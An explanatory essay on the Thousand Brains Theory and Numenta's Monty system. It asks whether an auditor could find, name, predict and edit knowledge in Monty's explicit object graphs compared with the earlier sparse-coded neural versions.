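# Thousand Brains systems and whether an auditor could read their many sparse object models

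## Cortical columns, object models and what an auditor needs to read

Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues at Numenta developed the Thousand Brains Theory to explain how the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns and recognizes objects. They propose that each cortical column, a small patch of this tissue, learns its own models of whole objects, so the neocortex has no single model of the world. In the theory, the columns exchange votes to settle what the animal is sensing. Since 2024 the theory has also been implemented in Monty, an open-source software system whose units store object models and vote in a similar way.

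Most current AI systems are large neural networks, which store what they have learned in a mass of numerical weights, with no labelled place for any one fact. An auditor (a person or tool that inspects a system's internals to find what it has learned and why it reached a result) has to recover the knowledge from those weights. A Thousand Brains system would give the auditor many overlapping models of the same things. It is not yet known whether that would make the work easier or harder, and the answer depends largely on how each model stores its information.

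### One finger on a coffee cup

The theory grew from an older proposal by the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he recorded from single neurons in the touch area of the cat's cortex and found vertical groups of cells, running through all the layers, that responded alike to a stimulus. He called these groups columns. He later argued that all regions of the neocortex are fundamentally the same, that they differ mostly in their inputs, and that the column is their repeating unit. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the concept, describes how the idea guided more than fifty years of research while the column's status as a basic unit remained controversial.

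Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* that Mountcastle's idea left a gap, because it was hard to say what a column could do that would account for all of cognition. They propose that every column, at every level, learns models of complete objects. On the usual view, by contrast, the first region of cortex to receive an input detects simple features, the next combines them, and whole objects appear only several levels up.

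A column receives very little input at any moment, so it has to learn through movement. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), the white paper that describes Monty, compares this to recognising a coffee cup with one finger. One touch on a smooth, curved surface could mean a cup, a bottle or a tin. The finger then slides up to a rim and sideways to a handle. Many objects have rims or handles, but few have them at that distance and in that direction from each other.

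The column can use the later touches only if it keeps track of where on the object the finger is. To explain how it could do this, Hawkins and colleagues borrow a mechanism from navigation. Grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many regularly spaced places as an animal walks, and the brain updates their activity from a copy of its movement commands, even in the dark. Because one group of grid cells repeats its pattern, the brain needs several groups with different spacings to identify a unique place. If each group distinguishes 20 positions before repeating, ten groups together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or some ten trillion. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that every column contains similar cells, which represent the fingertip's place on the cup as grid cells represent the body's place in a room. They cite grid-like activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the touch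 cortex of rats. This evidence falls well short of showing that every column has such cells, and they offer the wider claim as a proposal.

If Hawkins and colleagues are right, the brain has hundreds of models of a cup, some from vision and some from touch. The models differ because each is learned through a different set of sensors. A column's capacity is large but limited, so not every column can learn every object. An auditor of such a brain would find differing models of the cup in many columns and no model of it in others.

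### Frames, poses, votes and sparse codes

A *reference frame* is a coordinate system attached to an object. If the origin is at the centre of a cup's base, the top of the handle might be five centimetres out and eight centimetres up, and it keeps those coordinates when somebody turns the cup or carries it to another table. An *object model* is what one column has stored about one object, at its simplest a set of features at locations in such a frame. Models can also nest, so a cup with a printed logo needs only the cup's model, the logo's model and a stored displacement between the two.

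A *pose* is the location and orientation of a feature, such as a piece of rim, or of a whole object. Clay and colleagues give the arrangement of features more weight than the features themselves. Their example is fruit arranged in the shape of a face, which people see as a face although it has no eyes or nose.

Monty's counterpart of a column is the *learning module*. As its sensor moves, the module keeps a set of *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis specifies an object, its rotation and the sensor's location on it, and has a running score called its *evidence*. A *vote* is a set of scored hypotheses that one module sends to another. If one finger touches the rim of a mug while another touches the handle, the module for each finger has the mug among its hypotheses. Each module's vote also indicates where on the mug the other finger should be, given the distance between the two fingers. Hypotheses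 that do not fit that arrangement lose evidence relative to those that do. The messages follow a fixed format, the *Cortical Messaging Protocol*, which requires a pose and allows optional features. A vote does not include the curvature that the finger felt, and modules never send one another their models.

A *sparse distributed representation*, or sparse code, is a long list of bits with only a few on. A toy example might have ten bits with three on, but a usable code would have far more bits and a much smaller share of them on.

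| What the code stands for | Bits 1 to 10 | Bits that are on |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0100100010 | 2, 5, 9 |
| Bowl | 0100101000 | 2, 5, 7 |
| Stapler | 1000010001 | 1, 6, 10 |
| Cup or stapler, still undecided | 1100110011 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 |

The cup and the bowl share two on bits, so their *overlap* is 2, while the cup and the stapler have an overlap of 0. The last row is a *union*, in which both codes are active at once because the system has not yet identified the object. Bit 5 alone does not mean "cup", since it is also on for the bowl. The meaning is in the whole pattern, so a reader who watches one bit at a time will miss it.

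In the 2024 white paper, Monty stores each object as an explicit graph, a set of points in ordinary three-dimensional space with features attached, not as a sparse code. Sparse codes are used in the neural simulations behind the theory and may be used in future versions of Monty. Anyone judging the readability of a Thousand Brains system has to specify which of these they mean.

### From Numenta to an independent project

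Hawkins co-founded Palm Computing, the company behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, and in 2005 co-founded Numenta to reverse-engineer the neocortex and apply the results to AI. Numenta called its earlier work hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). The 2019 framework paper set out the theory under its present name, and Hawkins explained it to general readers in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*.

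In November 2024 Numenta announced that it was releasing the code under the MIT licence, which permits research and commercial use. The Gates Foundation provided part of the funding. Numenta's chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, told Reuters that the technology was "still early" (Nellis, *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*). The white paper followed in December and explained the name Monty as a tribute to Mountcastle. In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into a separate non-profit led by Viviane Clay, with seven other full-time staff and Hawkins on its board, while the company itself kept to deep learning. One reason the Thousand Brains Project gave for the separation was that a corporate buyer could otherwise have shelved the research.

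Open code lets an auditor check exactly how a module updates its scores, but it does not make the learned models readable, just as a published training script does not explain a neural network's weights. An auditor also cannot assume that findings about HTM apply to Monty, because Numenta said in a forum announcement that the HTM algorithms differ in many ways from the project's current work.

### The dispute over columns

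Neuroscientists disagree about whether the column is a functional unit. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed half a century of research and came to the "disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe three problems with the column concept that better methods have failed to remove.

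One problem with the idea of cortical columns is that they lack clear edges. In the touch cortex, responses shift abruptly every 500 micrometres or so, but stained tissue shows no matching borders. Mountcastle tried to defend the idea by proposing much thinner "minicolumns", but later work found that 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn. Responses in many areas are also not columnar. The primary auditory cortex, for example, has several maps of sound features, which often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between and within species. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond sharply to the orientation of a line but have no orientation columns, and 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes.

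Haueis and Margulies argue that the concept of the cortical column has failed at its central task, which was to identify a building block that performs the same computation everywhere. They do not conclude that columns are imaginary. Researchers who still want such a block might turn to the "canonical microcircuit", a recurring pattern of connections with no fixed spatial border, although nobody yet knows whether all mammals have it.

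*Columnar connectome* (2019) defends the idea of columns, citing a large literature, especially on the primate visual cortex, reporting that the tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference and respond together. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) collects evidence of modular organisation in animals as distant as the cat, the echidna and the platypus, most of it from primary sensory areas. This is good evidence that modules are common, but weaker evidence that they all compute the same thing, which the Thousand Brains Theory requires.

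The replies from Numenta's own forum are informal. In a summary that a user reposted in a thread on the Horton and Adams review, *The Cortical Column*, Ahmad concedes that the unit of computation is the layer of cells, not the minicolumn. But he was defending HTM, and his answer does not address the later claim about whole objects. In another thread, *Confusing cortical columns*, a contributor argues that what columns have in common outweighs their differences, partly because the human neocortex expanded too quickly to evolve many new functions. The contributor puts the expansion at tens of thousands of years, but the usual figure is closer to three million, which weakens the argument considerably. The contributor's second point, that people readily learn skills for which evolution never selected them, is better, though it supports a general learning method in the cortex and is little evidence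 about columns themselves.

The first of these problems, missing borders, does the theory little harm, because Hawkins and colleagues state in the 2019 paper that their column is "not a physically demarked entity" but a convenient name for about a square millimetre of cortex. Evidence that different patches of cortex run different computations would damage the theory much more.

The dispute matters much less for software. A learning module is a unit because programmers wrote it as one, with its own memory and a defined interface, and an auditor can list every module in a running copy of Monty. Clay and colleagues also say they may depart from biology wherever engineering works better, and they do not simulate the spikes of real neurons. If Horton and Adams are right, that would weaken the argument that this design must be able to do whatever the neocortex does because the neocortex is built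 the same way, but an auditor could still inspect the modules.

### Four tests of readability

Here, an object model is readable if an auditor can find a piece of knowledge in it, name it, predict behaviour from it, and change it with the expected effect. That knowledge might be the fact that a particular cup has a handle. A model that looks clear on a screen may not meet this standard.

To *find* the fact that this cup has a handle at this place, the auditor must be able to point to every stored item that holds it, including any copies. To *name* it, the auditor must say correctly what those items stand for. The auditor could find the items and still name them wrongly, because a group of bits that comes on every time the sensor reaches the handle may stand for something broader, such as any thin curved part.

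The *prediction* test checks whether the auditor can use the named content to predict what the system will do next. If the model places the cup's handle on the left, a sensor moving left from the body of the cup should detect the handle, and the evidence for the cup should rise. A wrong prediction suggests that the auditor misread the model or that something else in the system drives the behaviour. The *change* test is the most demanding. The auditor moves the stored handle to the other side, and the system should now predict it there, with no change to what it has learned about bowls and staplers. When many modules vote, editing one model may not change the system's behaviour, even if the auditor has read that model perfectly.

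A Thousand Brains system may be easier to read because each module holds a separate model of an object, in coordinates that an auditor can plot and compare with the real object. The modules also communicate in one fixed format, so the auditor can follow how they reached a joint answer.

A Thousand Brains system could be harder to read because its knowledge of one object is spread across many different models, so an auditor cannot learn everything the system knows about the object from any single model. If those models consist of sparse codes in networks of simulated neurons, the auditor must also decode each one before comparing them.

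Both sides can cite the same passage in the white paper. Clay and colleagues explain that they deliberately simplified many components of the December 2024 version of Monty so that people could visualise, debug and understand the system, but they add that "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components" may replace them in later versions.

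## The case for easier reading, from Monty's explicit object models

In the 2024 white paper, Monty's designers give ease of interpretation and debugging as one reason for storing objects as explicit graphs. They argue that a person can look at a plot of the stored points and check the sums a module uses to score its candidates.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for the storage and scoring rules and reports the first measurements of how well Monty recognizes objects. Everything below concerns this graph-based Monty, with one learning module unless stated otherwise.

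### What a module stores

A sensor in Monty sees a small patch of surface, 64 by 64 pixels in the 2025 experiments, and reduces it to a short message about the point at the patch's centre:

message = (location, orientation, other features)

The location is three coordinates measured relative to the body. The orientation combines the surface normal (the direction pointing straight out of the surface) with the directions in which the surface curves most and least. The other features in these experiments were colour and the strength of the curvature.

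When a module meets a new object, it opens an empty coordinate system and puts the sensor at an arbitrary starting place in it. As the sensor moves, the module subtracts the old location from the new one, turns that displacement to line up with the object's own axes, and adds it to the last position. Sailors call this dead reckoning. At each stop the module stores a point *i* with a location *x*, a local orientation *R* and a set of features *n*. The model of the object is the set of those points:

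model = { (*xᵢ*, *Rᵢ*, *nᵢ*) }

A Monty module stores its knowledge of a particular object only in its model of that object. In the 2025 tests, the experimenters gave Monty each object's identity and orientation during learning. They showed each object from 14 directions, matching the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and a rule against near-duplicate points kept the models sparse. After learning 77 objects, Monty had stored about 4 million numbers, or roughly 50,000 per object. A plot of one object's numbers looks like the object, though nobody would read them as a list.

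A plot can also show what the module has not learned. In one experiment the sensor stayed at a fixed spot, so a single view covered only one side of each object. Monty identified about 50% of objects after learning from one view and 88% after learning from eight. An auditor who plotted the one-view models should have seen surfaces with the far side missing. But a gap may mean either that the object has no surface there or that the sensor never covered that area, and the stored points do not show which.

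### How the scores change

Recognition begins with every possibility open. The module treats each stored point on each known object as a place where the sensor might be. For each one it works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored orientation to match the sensed one:

object's rotation = sensed orientation × (stored orientation)⁻¹

Usually two rotations fit, because a direction of curvature looks the same when reversed. On a flat or spherical patch, any rotation about the surface normal fits, so the module samples several. It ends up with thousands of hypotheses. Because the module calculates rotations instead of picking them from remembered views, it can recognize a mug at an angle that wasn't in its training.

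The Thousand Brains Project's software documentation gives the scoring rules on its *Evidence Based Learning Module* page. Every score starts at zero, and matching features can raise it by up to 1 at the first touch. After each later movement, the module rotates the sensor's displacement to fit the hypothesis, adds it to the hypothesized location, and searches for stored points near the new location.

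If the module finds no stored point within the search radius, it subtracts 1 from the score. If it finds one, it compares the stored and sensed orientations and changes the score by anything from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for a perfect fit. Matching features then add between 0 and 1, so the total change at any step lies between −1 and 2. If several stored points fall inside the radius, only the best match counts. By default, the module adds each change to the old total at full weight, so early evidence keeps its full weight.

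Colour can raise a score but never lower it, because the designers want a module trained on a red mug to recognize a blue one. Leadholm and colleagues point out that a heart symbol is still a heart in any colour. "Shape" in this rule means the location and orientation of surfaces. Most people would also call the strength of the curvature shape, but here it counts as a feature, so it can only raise the score.

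The module stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. The Thousand Brains Project expresses the margin as a percentage of the leading score, so at 20% every other hypothesis must score below 80% of the leading score. If every stored object has only negative evidence, the module treats the sensed object as new and builds a model of it. If neither happens within the step limit, which was 500 in the 2025 tests, the run times out and the leading hypothesis becomes the answer.

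Two efficiency measures in the software could mislead someone reading the scores. The module stops updating hypotheses that score far below the top one, so a low score late in a run may date from much earlier. Users can also set a sensor to send messages only when what it senses has changed significantly. A flat stretch in the evidence may then mean that no message arrived.

### Three steps on a mug

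The scores in this example are invented. A sensor is exploring a red mug, and an auditor follows two of the module's many hypotheses. In one, the object is an upright mug and the sensor is on its wall, just below the level of the handle. In the other, the object is an upright soup can with a red label.

| Step | What the sensor reports | Mug: shape + features | Mug total | Can: shape + features | Can total |
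|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, curved wall | 0 + 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Three centimetres up, more red wall | 0.9 + 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 + 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Four centimetres outward, a thin red handle | 0.9 + 0.6 | 3.7 | −1 + 0 | 1.4 |

At step 1, the auditor sees a candidate location on each of two plotted objects, with the can slightly ahead. The feature scores show that the can leads because its stored red is a little closer to the red the sensor found. Shape has contributed nothing because there has been no movement yet.

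At step 2, both hypothesized locations have moved up three centimetres, and each is now on a stored wall. The orientations fit equally well. The can still leads because of its colour, but with a 20% margin any rival scoring above 1.92 stays in contention, and the mug is at 2.2. Someone reading the log at this step could say that the module favours the wrong object because of colour, and that checking for the handle would distinguish the two.

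In step 3, the sensor moves to the handle. On the mug model, the new location falls among stored handle points whose orientations match. On the can model, it falls in empty space four centimetres from the wall, and the can's score drops by 1. The cut-off is now 2.96, which excludes the can. If these were the only two hypotheses, the module would report a mug.

The auditor can also calculate from the log how much shape and features each contributed to the result. Shape supplies 1.9 points of the mug's final 2.3-point lead, and features supply 0.4. Without the features, the mug still wins by 1.8 to −0.1. With a large neural network, estimating how much colour contributed to one decision usually takes a separate experiment, and the estimate depends on the method.

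Leadholm and colleagues publish a trace of this kind from a real run. The sensor moved onto the handle of a mug, made a large jump to the rim and returned to the handle. The evidence started out fairly even across objects, then fell quickly at locations on the wrong objects and stayed high on the mug. Each touch found a red patch that was flat or curved, which would have fit a bowl just as well, so only the arrangement of the patches identified the mug.

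### Seventy-seven household objects

A readable model is of little use if the system cannot recognize anything with it, so Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on the YCB set, a standard collection of 77 household objects that includes cutlery, boxes, cups and fruit. Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
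| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Same rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise and every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise shifted each sensed location randomly, with a standard deviation of two millimetres, and disturbed the sensed orientations, colours and curvatures. Monty had never trained with noise or altered colours. Even at familiar rotations, the sensor took a new path over the object, so the module could not simply replay its training. However, the percentages include runs that timed out with the right object ranked first.

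Monty achieves these results with the plotted points as its only memory of the objects, so an auditor who reads those points is reading the same model Monty uses. Some explanation methods for neural networks instead give an auditor a simplified picture made afterwards, which may not match what the network does.

The last row of the table shows how an auditor could read a rule correctly and still misjudge its effect. A false colour lowered Monty's accuracy by 15 percentage points, even though colour can never count against a hypothesis. An auditor who knew only that rule might have expected a false colour to do little more than slow Monty down. The Thousand Brains Project explains that the module compares scores, so a bonus for one hypothesis is in effect a penalty for the rest. When everything looks blue, any object stored in a similar blue can gain at each step, while a red mug gains nothing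 from its colour. Accuracy was still 73.1%, which Leadholm and colleagues rightly emphasize is high for objects without their usual colours.

### Similarity and symmetry

On two occasions the team read Monty's internal state and compared it with something that people already knew about the objects.

The first comparison used ten objects that a person would sort into cutlery, boxes and cups. Monty explored each object and gave all ten an evidence score. If the knife also scores high when Monty explores a fork, the two count as similar. A tree diagram built from these scores grouped the objects much as a person would. Three handleless cups of similar size were closer to one another than to the mug. A mostly yellow cup was far from a mostly yellow sugar box, so colour was not driving the grouping.

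This result is encouraging, but the test was small. The team chose ten objects that fall into obvious groups by shape, and most methods sensitive to shape would probably separate forks from boxes. A harder test would use all 77 objects and have people predict, from the plots alone, which pairs Monty confuses.

The work on symmetry is stronger evidence because the team checked its reading with a separate measurement. A plain bowl looks the same at any rotation about its vertical axis, so several rotations keep equally high scores and Monty cannot single one out. If the leading rotations all belong to one object and the set stays almost unchanged for more than five consecutive steps, Monty classifies them as equivalent. Leadholm and colleagues define such symmetry as "poses that cannot be distinguished by sensorimotor exploration of an object".

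Monty might report that rotations are equivalent only because it stopped too soon. To check, the team rotated each object's stored points into the supposedly equivalent positions and measured the average distance from each point in one copy to the nearest point in the other. These copies almost coincided, while copies at randomly chosen rotations did not. The team ran the check on all 77 objects, at five new rotations each and with noise. An auditor who reads "these rotations are equivalent" in Monty's state can therefore usually take it as a fact about the object.

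The finding also affects how to read the rotation errors in the results table. For a symmetric object, the team measured the error from whichever equivalent rotation was nearest to the true one. This method is reasonable for a bowl, but it would hide mistakes if Monty declared symmetry too easily, which is why the separate measurement was needed.

### The tools, and the absence of an outside audit

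Anyone can repeat readings like these with the tools that come with the software. The Thousand Brains Project's *Logging and Analysis* describes a short script that loads the stored models and one more command that plots the mug. Each model has separate fields for locations, surface normals and other features, with a key defining every feature column. Another script plots the evidence for up to four objects at every step, next to the observation that changed it. A companion package, tbp.plot, lets the user scrub through a run and inspect the hypotheses at any moment.

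The most detailed log records every step, including the pixels from the sensor, but it is off by default. The Thousand Brains Project advises users to limit it to a few objects and a few runs because the files grow so quickly. An auditor called in after a mistake might therefore find only a one-line summary of the run. A separate logger saves the sequence of actions and the target object so that a user can reproduce the episode exactly, but someone has to switch it on beforehand. Exact replay also works only in simulation, because a robot that misidentified a mug in a real kitchen could not get the same light and the same touches again.

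The present loggers also collect data only at fixed points, at the end of a step, an episode or a longer cycle. *333 Telemetry collection is configurable down to the Python module level*, a plan posted on the project's forum, would replace them with a stream of events that the software emits as they happen. That would help an auditor who needs to know what happened within a step.

A limited search turned up no independent audit or interpretability study of Monty. Every published reading of its internal state mentioned here comes from its developers, who know which plots to draw and what the fields mean, and who chose the examples. Their experience shows that they can read Monty, which is an advantage over large neural networks, whose developers often cannot read them. It is untested whether an outsider with the code, the logs and a week would reach correct conclusions.

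### One module against the four tests

Finding a piece of knowledge is nearly as easy as the designers claim. To find the mug's handle, an auditor opens the mug's model and selects the points where the handle sticks out. The model has no entry called "handle", so the auditor has to decide where the handle begins, but the points are all in one place and the auditor can list them.

A single module could still hold duplicate models of the same object. When Monty learns without labels and fails to recognize a familiar mug, it builds a new model with a name such as "new_object0". An auditor who corrected the first model might never notice the second. The 2025 tests avoided this because the experimenters supplied the names. Leadholm and colleagues say that Monty is designed mainly for learning without labels, but they left that mode for later work.

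The explicit graph has its clearest advantage in naming. The programmers decided in advance that one number is a height and another a hue, so the auditor does not have to infer what the numbers mean. The names of whole objects come from the training labels. Without labels, the auditor would have to plot "new_object0" and recognize it by eye, which is easy for a mug but harder for one of two similar cups.

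Given a hypothesis and a movement, an auditor can calculate where the sensor should land, what it should detect there and how much the hypothesis's score should change. The final answer is much harder to predict, because thousands of hypotheses compete and a small difference in colour may determine which of two similar objects wins. In practice, the auditor would run Monty and watch. A fair test, which nobody appears to have published, would give people the stored models and ask them to predict which objects Monty will mistake for which, before they see any results.

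The rules suggest that changes should work too. The module calculates the evidence for each object from that object's points alone, so moving the mug's handle leaves the stored bowl and stapler unchanged. Leadholm and colleagues ran a related test, though they did not edit a finished model. They taught Monty the 77 objects one after another and tested it on all the earlier ones as it went. Accuracy declined only slightly, which they attribute to similar objects interfering with one another at recognition. A vision transformer, a common type of image-recognition network, forgot earlier objects when they trained it in the same way, because learning each new object altered weights it needed to recognize the earlier ones.

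An auditor who moved the handle in the mug's model would have to remove every handle point from the old side. Only the best match within the search radius counts, so a few leftover points would still score well there, and Monty would accept a handle on either side. The auditor would also need to test similar objects. The module picks its answer by comparing scores, so a change to the mug's model may alter how Monty identifies a cup, even though the cup's own model is untouched.

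### What a readable mug can prove

A sceptic may still think that this proves little, because the experiments used 77 rigid objects, one at a time, in a simulator. Almost any system is legible if it is small enough, and a person can judge a plot of a mug because everyone knows what mugs look like. Leadholm and colleagues are open about the limits of their experiments, which did not test objects that move or change, objects that Monty must represent as combinations of parts, or actions that alter the world. When a reader of the white paper objected on the project's forum that most real cases need many sensors, Clay and colleagues answered that they were focusing on one sensor at this stage of development to make sure that a single learning module works properly. That order of work is sensible, but it does not yet resolve the objection.

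Monty is easier to read because of its format, not just its small size. Every stored number has a declared meaning and every object has its own set of points, so a seventy-eighth object would add another set without changing the others. The vision transformer learned the same 77 objects and, with prior training on 14 million images, matched Monty at naming them. But no table gives the meaning of each of its roughly 86 million weights, even when it is restricted to household objects.

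The objection is stronger when it concerns what the models represent. In the Thousand Brains Theory, reference frames hold everything a person knows, including ideas about society and mathematics. An auditor can compare a plotted mug with a real one to check whether the handle is in the right place, but a plotted model of inflation or a legal duty has no real object to compare it with, and it is not obvious what its three axes would measure. The 2025 results don't show how readable such a model would be.

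Keeping a separate model of every object also means that the computation needed for recognition grows in proportion to the number of models, because the module has to consider all of them. Leadholm and colleagues expect future learning rules to reduce this computation by merging models and letting objects share parts. A shared handle would take less memory, but an auditor who moved it on one mug would then have to find out which other objects use it.

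## The case for harder reading, from the theory's own neural networks

Clay and colleagues concede in the white paper that the neural components that may one day replace Monty's graphs would be "more inscrutable". They expect the project to bring together Numenta's earlier work on sparse codes, grid cells and simulated neurons. They also allow a learning module to take any internal form, as long as it sends and receives messages in the standard format. A later version of Monty could therefore keep its readable messages but use object models that nobody can plot.

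Numenta published neural versions of these object models in 2017 and 2019, and they are the best available guide to what an auditor would face. Both networks learn an object as a set of features at locations, as Monty does. But they store that set in groups of cells and the connections between them, so an auditor would find no coordinates or graph inside.

### Two layers in one column

*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) simulated a cortical column as two layers of cells. The input layer represents what the sensor is touching and where that is on the object, and the output layer represents which object it is.

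The input layer has 2,400 cells, arranged in 150 minicolumns of 16. A feature such as a piece of rim always activates the same ten minicolumns, and the location determines which cell fires in each. During learning, the network selects one cell in each active minicolumn and connects it to the current location signal. When the same location recurs, the connection primes that cell, making it ready to fire but still silent. If the rim input then arrives, the primed cell fires slightly before the other 15 cells in its minicolumn and suppresses them.

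"Rim on the left" and "rim on the right" therefore use the same ten minicolumns but usually different cells within them. If the location signal has primed no cells in these minicolumns, all 160 cells fire, and their activity represents a rim without specifying its location.

The output layer has 4,096 cells. When the network learns a new object, it selects about 40 of them and keeps them on while the sensor moves around the object. At each stop, it strengthens their connections from active input cells and weakens those from inactive ones. A connection has full effect above a threshold strength and none below it. After training, touching any learned part of a mug tends to activate the cells selected for that mug.

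Most touches fit several objects, so the first one usually activates a union of several object codes. At the next touch, only the cells supported by both touches stay active. If the first touch fits a mug or a bowl and the next fits a mug or a jug, only the mug's code stays active. Neighbouring columns narrow the options in the same way, because output cells that represent the same object support one another across columns. In one example, a single column needed eleven touches to identify an object, while three connected columns needed four.

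Each object in these tests was an abstract set of ten features at ten locations. The team drew the features from a shared pool so that one touch would rarely identify the object. In the capacity test, which used a pool of 5,000 features and allowed three touches, a single column recognized every object until it had learned more than 400. The limit comes from the output cells, which gain connections with every object they help to represent and eventually turn on for patterns they never learned. The column still had plenty of unused codes, since there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose ten minicolumns from 150. Adding columns raised the limit only slightly.

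Hawkins and colleagues had no mechanism for producing the location signal, so they supplied it in the simulation as a list of 2,400 bits, with ten random bits turned on for each location.

### Locations with a random starting point

Lewis, Purdy and colleagues (2019), in *Locations in the Neocortex*, replaced the supplied signal with modules that work like grid cells. A module is a sheet of cells with a bump of activity on it, and the bump's position is called its *phase*. When the sensor moves, the bump moves too. If it runs off one edge of the sheet it comes back at the opposite edge, much as a clock hand passes twelve and starts again:

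new phase = (old phase + *M* × movement) mod 1

*M* converts the sensor's movement into the module's own scale and direction, and "mod 1" wraps the result. In the simulations, every module repeated at the same distance, half the width of the largest object, but each lay at a different angle. As with grid cells in the brain, identifying one place takes several modules together.

When the system encounters a new object, each module starts its bump at a random phase. Movement alone then determines where the bump goes. The invented numbers below show this along a straight line for two modules that repeat at different distances.

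| Sensor's place | Module A, repeating every 5 cm | Module B, repeating every 7 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Mug, starting point | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mug, 8 cm along | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Bowl, starting point | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Bowl, 8 cm along | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The same eight-centimetre movement leads to different phases on the mug and the bowl. This is deliberate, because it gives each object its own location codes, including codes for places the sensor has not yet visited.

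At each stop, the network connects the active location cells and the active sensory cells in both directions. During recognition, a touch recalls every location where the network has learned that feature, and each module has one bump per candidate location. The next movement shifts all the bumps together. Their new positions predict what the sensor should feel, and the next touch removes the candidates whose predictions were wrong.

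The 2019 network has no output layer, so it has no fixed code for the mug. It has a different location code for each of the mug's ten points. The team counted the mug as recognized when the active code exactly matched the one stored for that point and did not belong to any other object.

The test objects were flat patterns of ten points on a four-by-four grid. Lewis and colleagues compared the network with an ideal observer, a program that checks each sequence of touches and movements against a complete list of the objects. In a test with 100 objects built from only ten different features, a network with ten modules of 40 × 40 cells was almost as quick as the ideal observer. With 30 × 30 cells per module, it took longer but always succeeded eventually. With 27 × 27, it often failed no matter how many touches it had.

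Common features cause these failures. If a feature occurs in hundreds of places, touching it activates so many location cells that they happen to include most of the cells representing places where the sensor could not be. A sensory cell responds to a location once 80% of that location's cells are active, so the network starts to make false predictions. Capacity rose in proportion to the size of the modules and the variety of features, but adding modules brought diminishing returns. The network is much less likely to fail on an object with at least one fairly rare feature, because that feature gives it few candidates to start from.

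Both networks do less than Monty. The 2019 version recognizes an object only in the orientation it learned. *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells* (Roux and van den Heever, 2022) extended the approach to rotated objects by adding cells that respond to orientation. An auditor would also have to decode these cells, because the same sensor movement shifts the bumps differently when the object has turned.

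### Looking for the handle

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the 2017 network, after learning 400 objects, has stored the mug's handle. The mug's code is a set of 40 cells determined by the network's random initial wiring. Nothing about those cells resembles a mug, and the mug's code need not resemble a cup's. If the network were retrained from a different random start, it could recognize the same objects equally well with entirely different cells, and the auditor's notes on the first network would be useless for the second.

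Single cells would be even harder to interpret. With 400 codes of 40 cells each spread over 4,096 output cells, each cell belongs to about four codes on average. An auditor who saw a cell fire for the mug might label it "mug" and later find it firing for a stapler, a shoe and a lamp. The four objects share the cell by chance, so no common property explains the overlap. Input cells are probably shared even more widely. If all 4,000 learned feature-and-location pairs were different, each input cell would take part in about 17 of them.

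The 2019 network has the same problem. In a run with 50 objects, it learned 500 places using modules of 100 cells, so each location cell represented about five places, often on different objects. Even a whole minicolumn was ambiguous, because each of the run's 40 features used ten of the 150 minicolumns, so each minicolumn belonged to two or three features on average.

A handle is also larger than a single feature, so these networks would represent it as several curved pieces at neighbouring locations, with a separate code for each piece and none for the whole. In a plot of Monty's stored points, the pieces would at least lie next to one another. In the 2017 simulation, neighbouring locations had unrelated codes because the team assigned the bits at random. Hawkins and colleagues say the model requires nearby locations to have similar codes, which would help a reader, but they didn't build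 this into the tests.

The activity for a single touch also depends on what came before it. The same piece of rim activates 160 input cells when the network has no information about the sensor's location, but only ten once the location is certain. An auditor comparing snapshots of the two cases could easily mistake one feature for two.

Recognition tests can also miss models that a network has stored. Lewis and colleagues point out that their network might store many more object models than it can recognize, because its location layers become too crowded for recognition before it runs out of storage. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that such a network has no model of a mug just because it fails to recognize one.

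Changing a stored fact is harder than finding it. In the 2017 network, an output cell needs only three active connections from the input layer to become a candidate for firing. If all ten input cells for a piece of handle connect to one of the mug's output cells, the auditor must cut eight of those connections to stop the handle from supporting that cell, then do the same for most of the mug's other 39 output cells. This spare capacity would protect the network from a careless edit, just as it helps the network cope with noise. The network recognized objects with no loss of accuracy when 20% of the active bits in the feature signal, or 40% in the location signal, were replaced.

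In the 2019 network, the auditor would have to edit the connections both to and from the location layer. Cutting only the connections from it would stop the network from predicting a handle at that place. If the sensor then touched a handle anyway, the remaining connections would still activate the old location on the mug.

### Decoding with a record of the inputs

An auditor who can inspect every cell and connection, and who has a record of what the network sensed during training, can still recover most of the network's knowledge. Both teams had to do some of this decoding to score their experiments.

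Hawkins and colleagues saved the output pattern for every object during training. After each test touch, they counted how many active cells the current pattern shared with each saved one. They scored an object as recognized if this overlap exceeded 30 cells for the right object and fell below 30 for all the others. An auditor could use the saved patterns as a dictionary. The pairing of patterns with objects would be arbitrary, but reliable for the network it came from.

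To find out what the network has stored about the mug, the auditor would trace the connections of the mug's 40 output cells back to the input layer. The connections of any one output cell would mix about four objects, but input cells that connect to nearly all 40 almost certainly belong to the mug. The auditor could then use the training record to see which of those input cells fired together and what the sensor was touching at the time, and label each group accordingly. Hawkins and colleagues do not report reading their network this way, but their learning rule implies that the method should work below the capacity limit.

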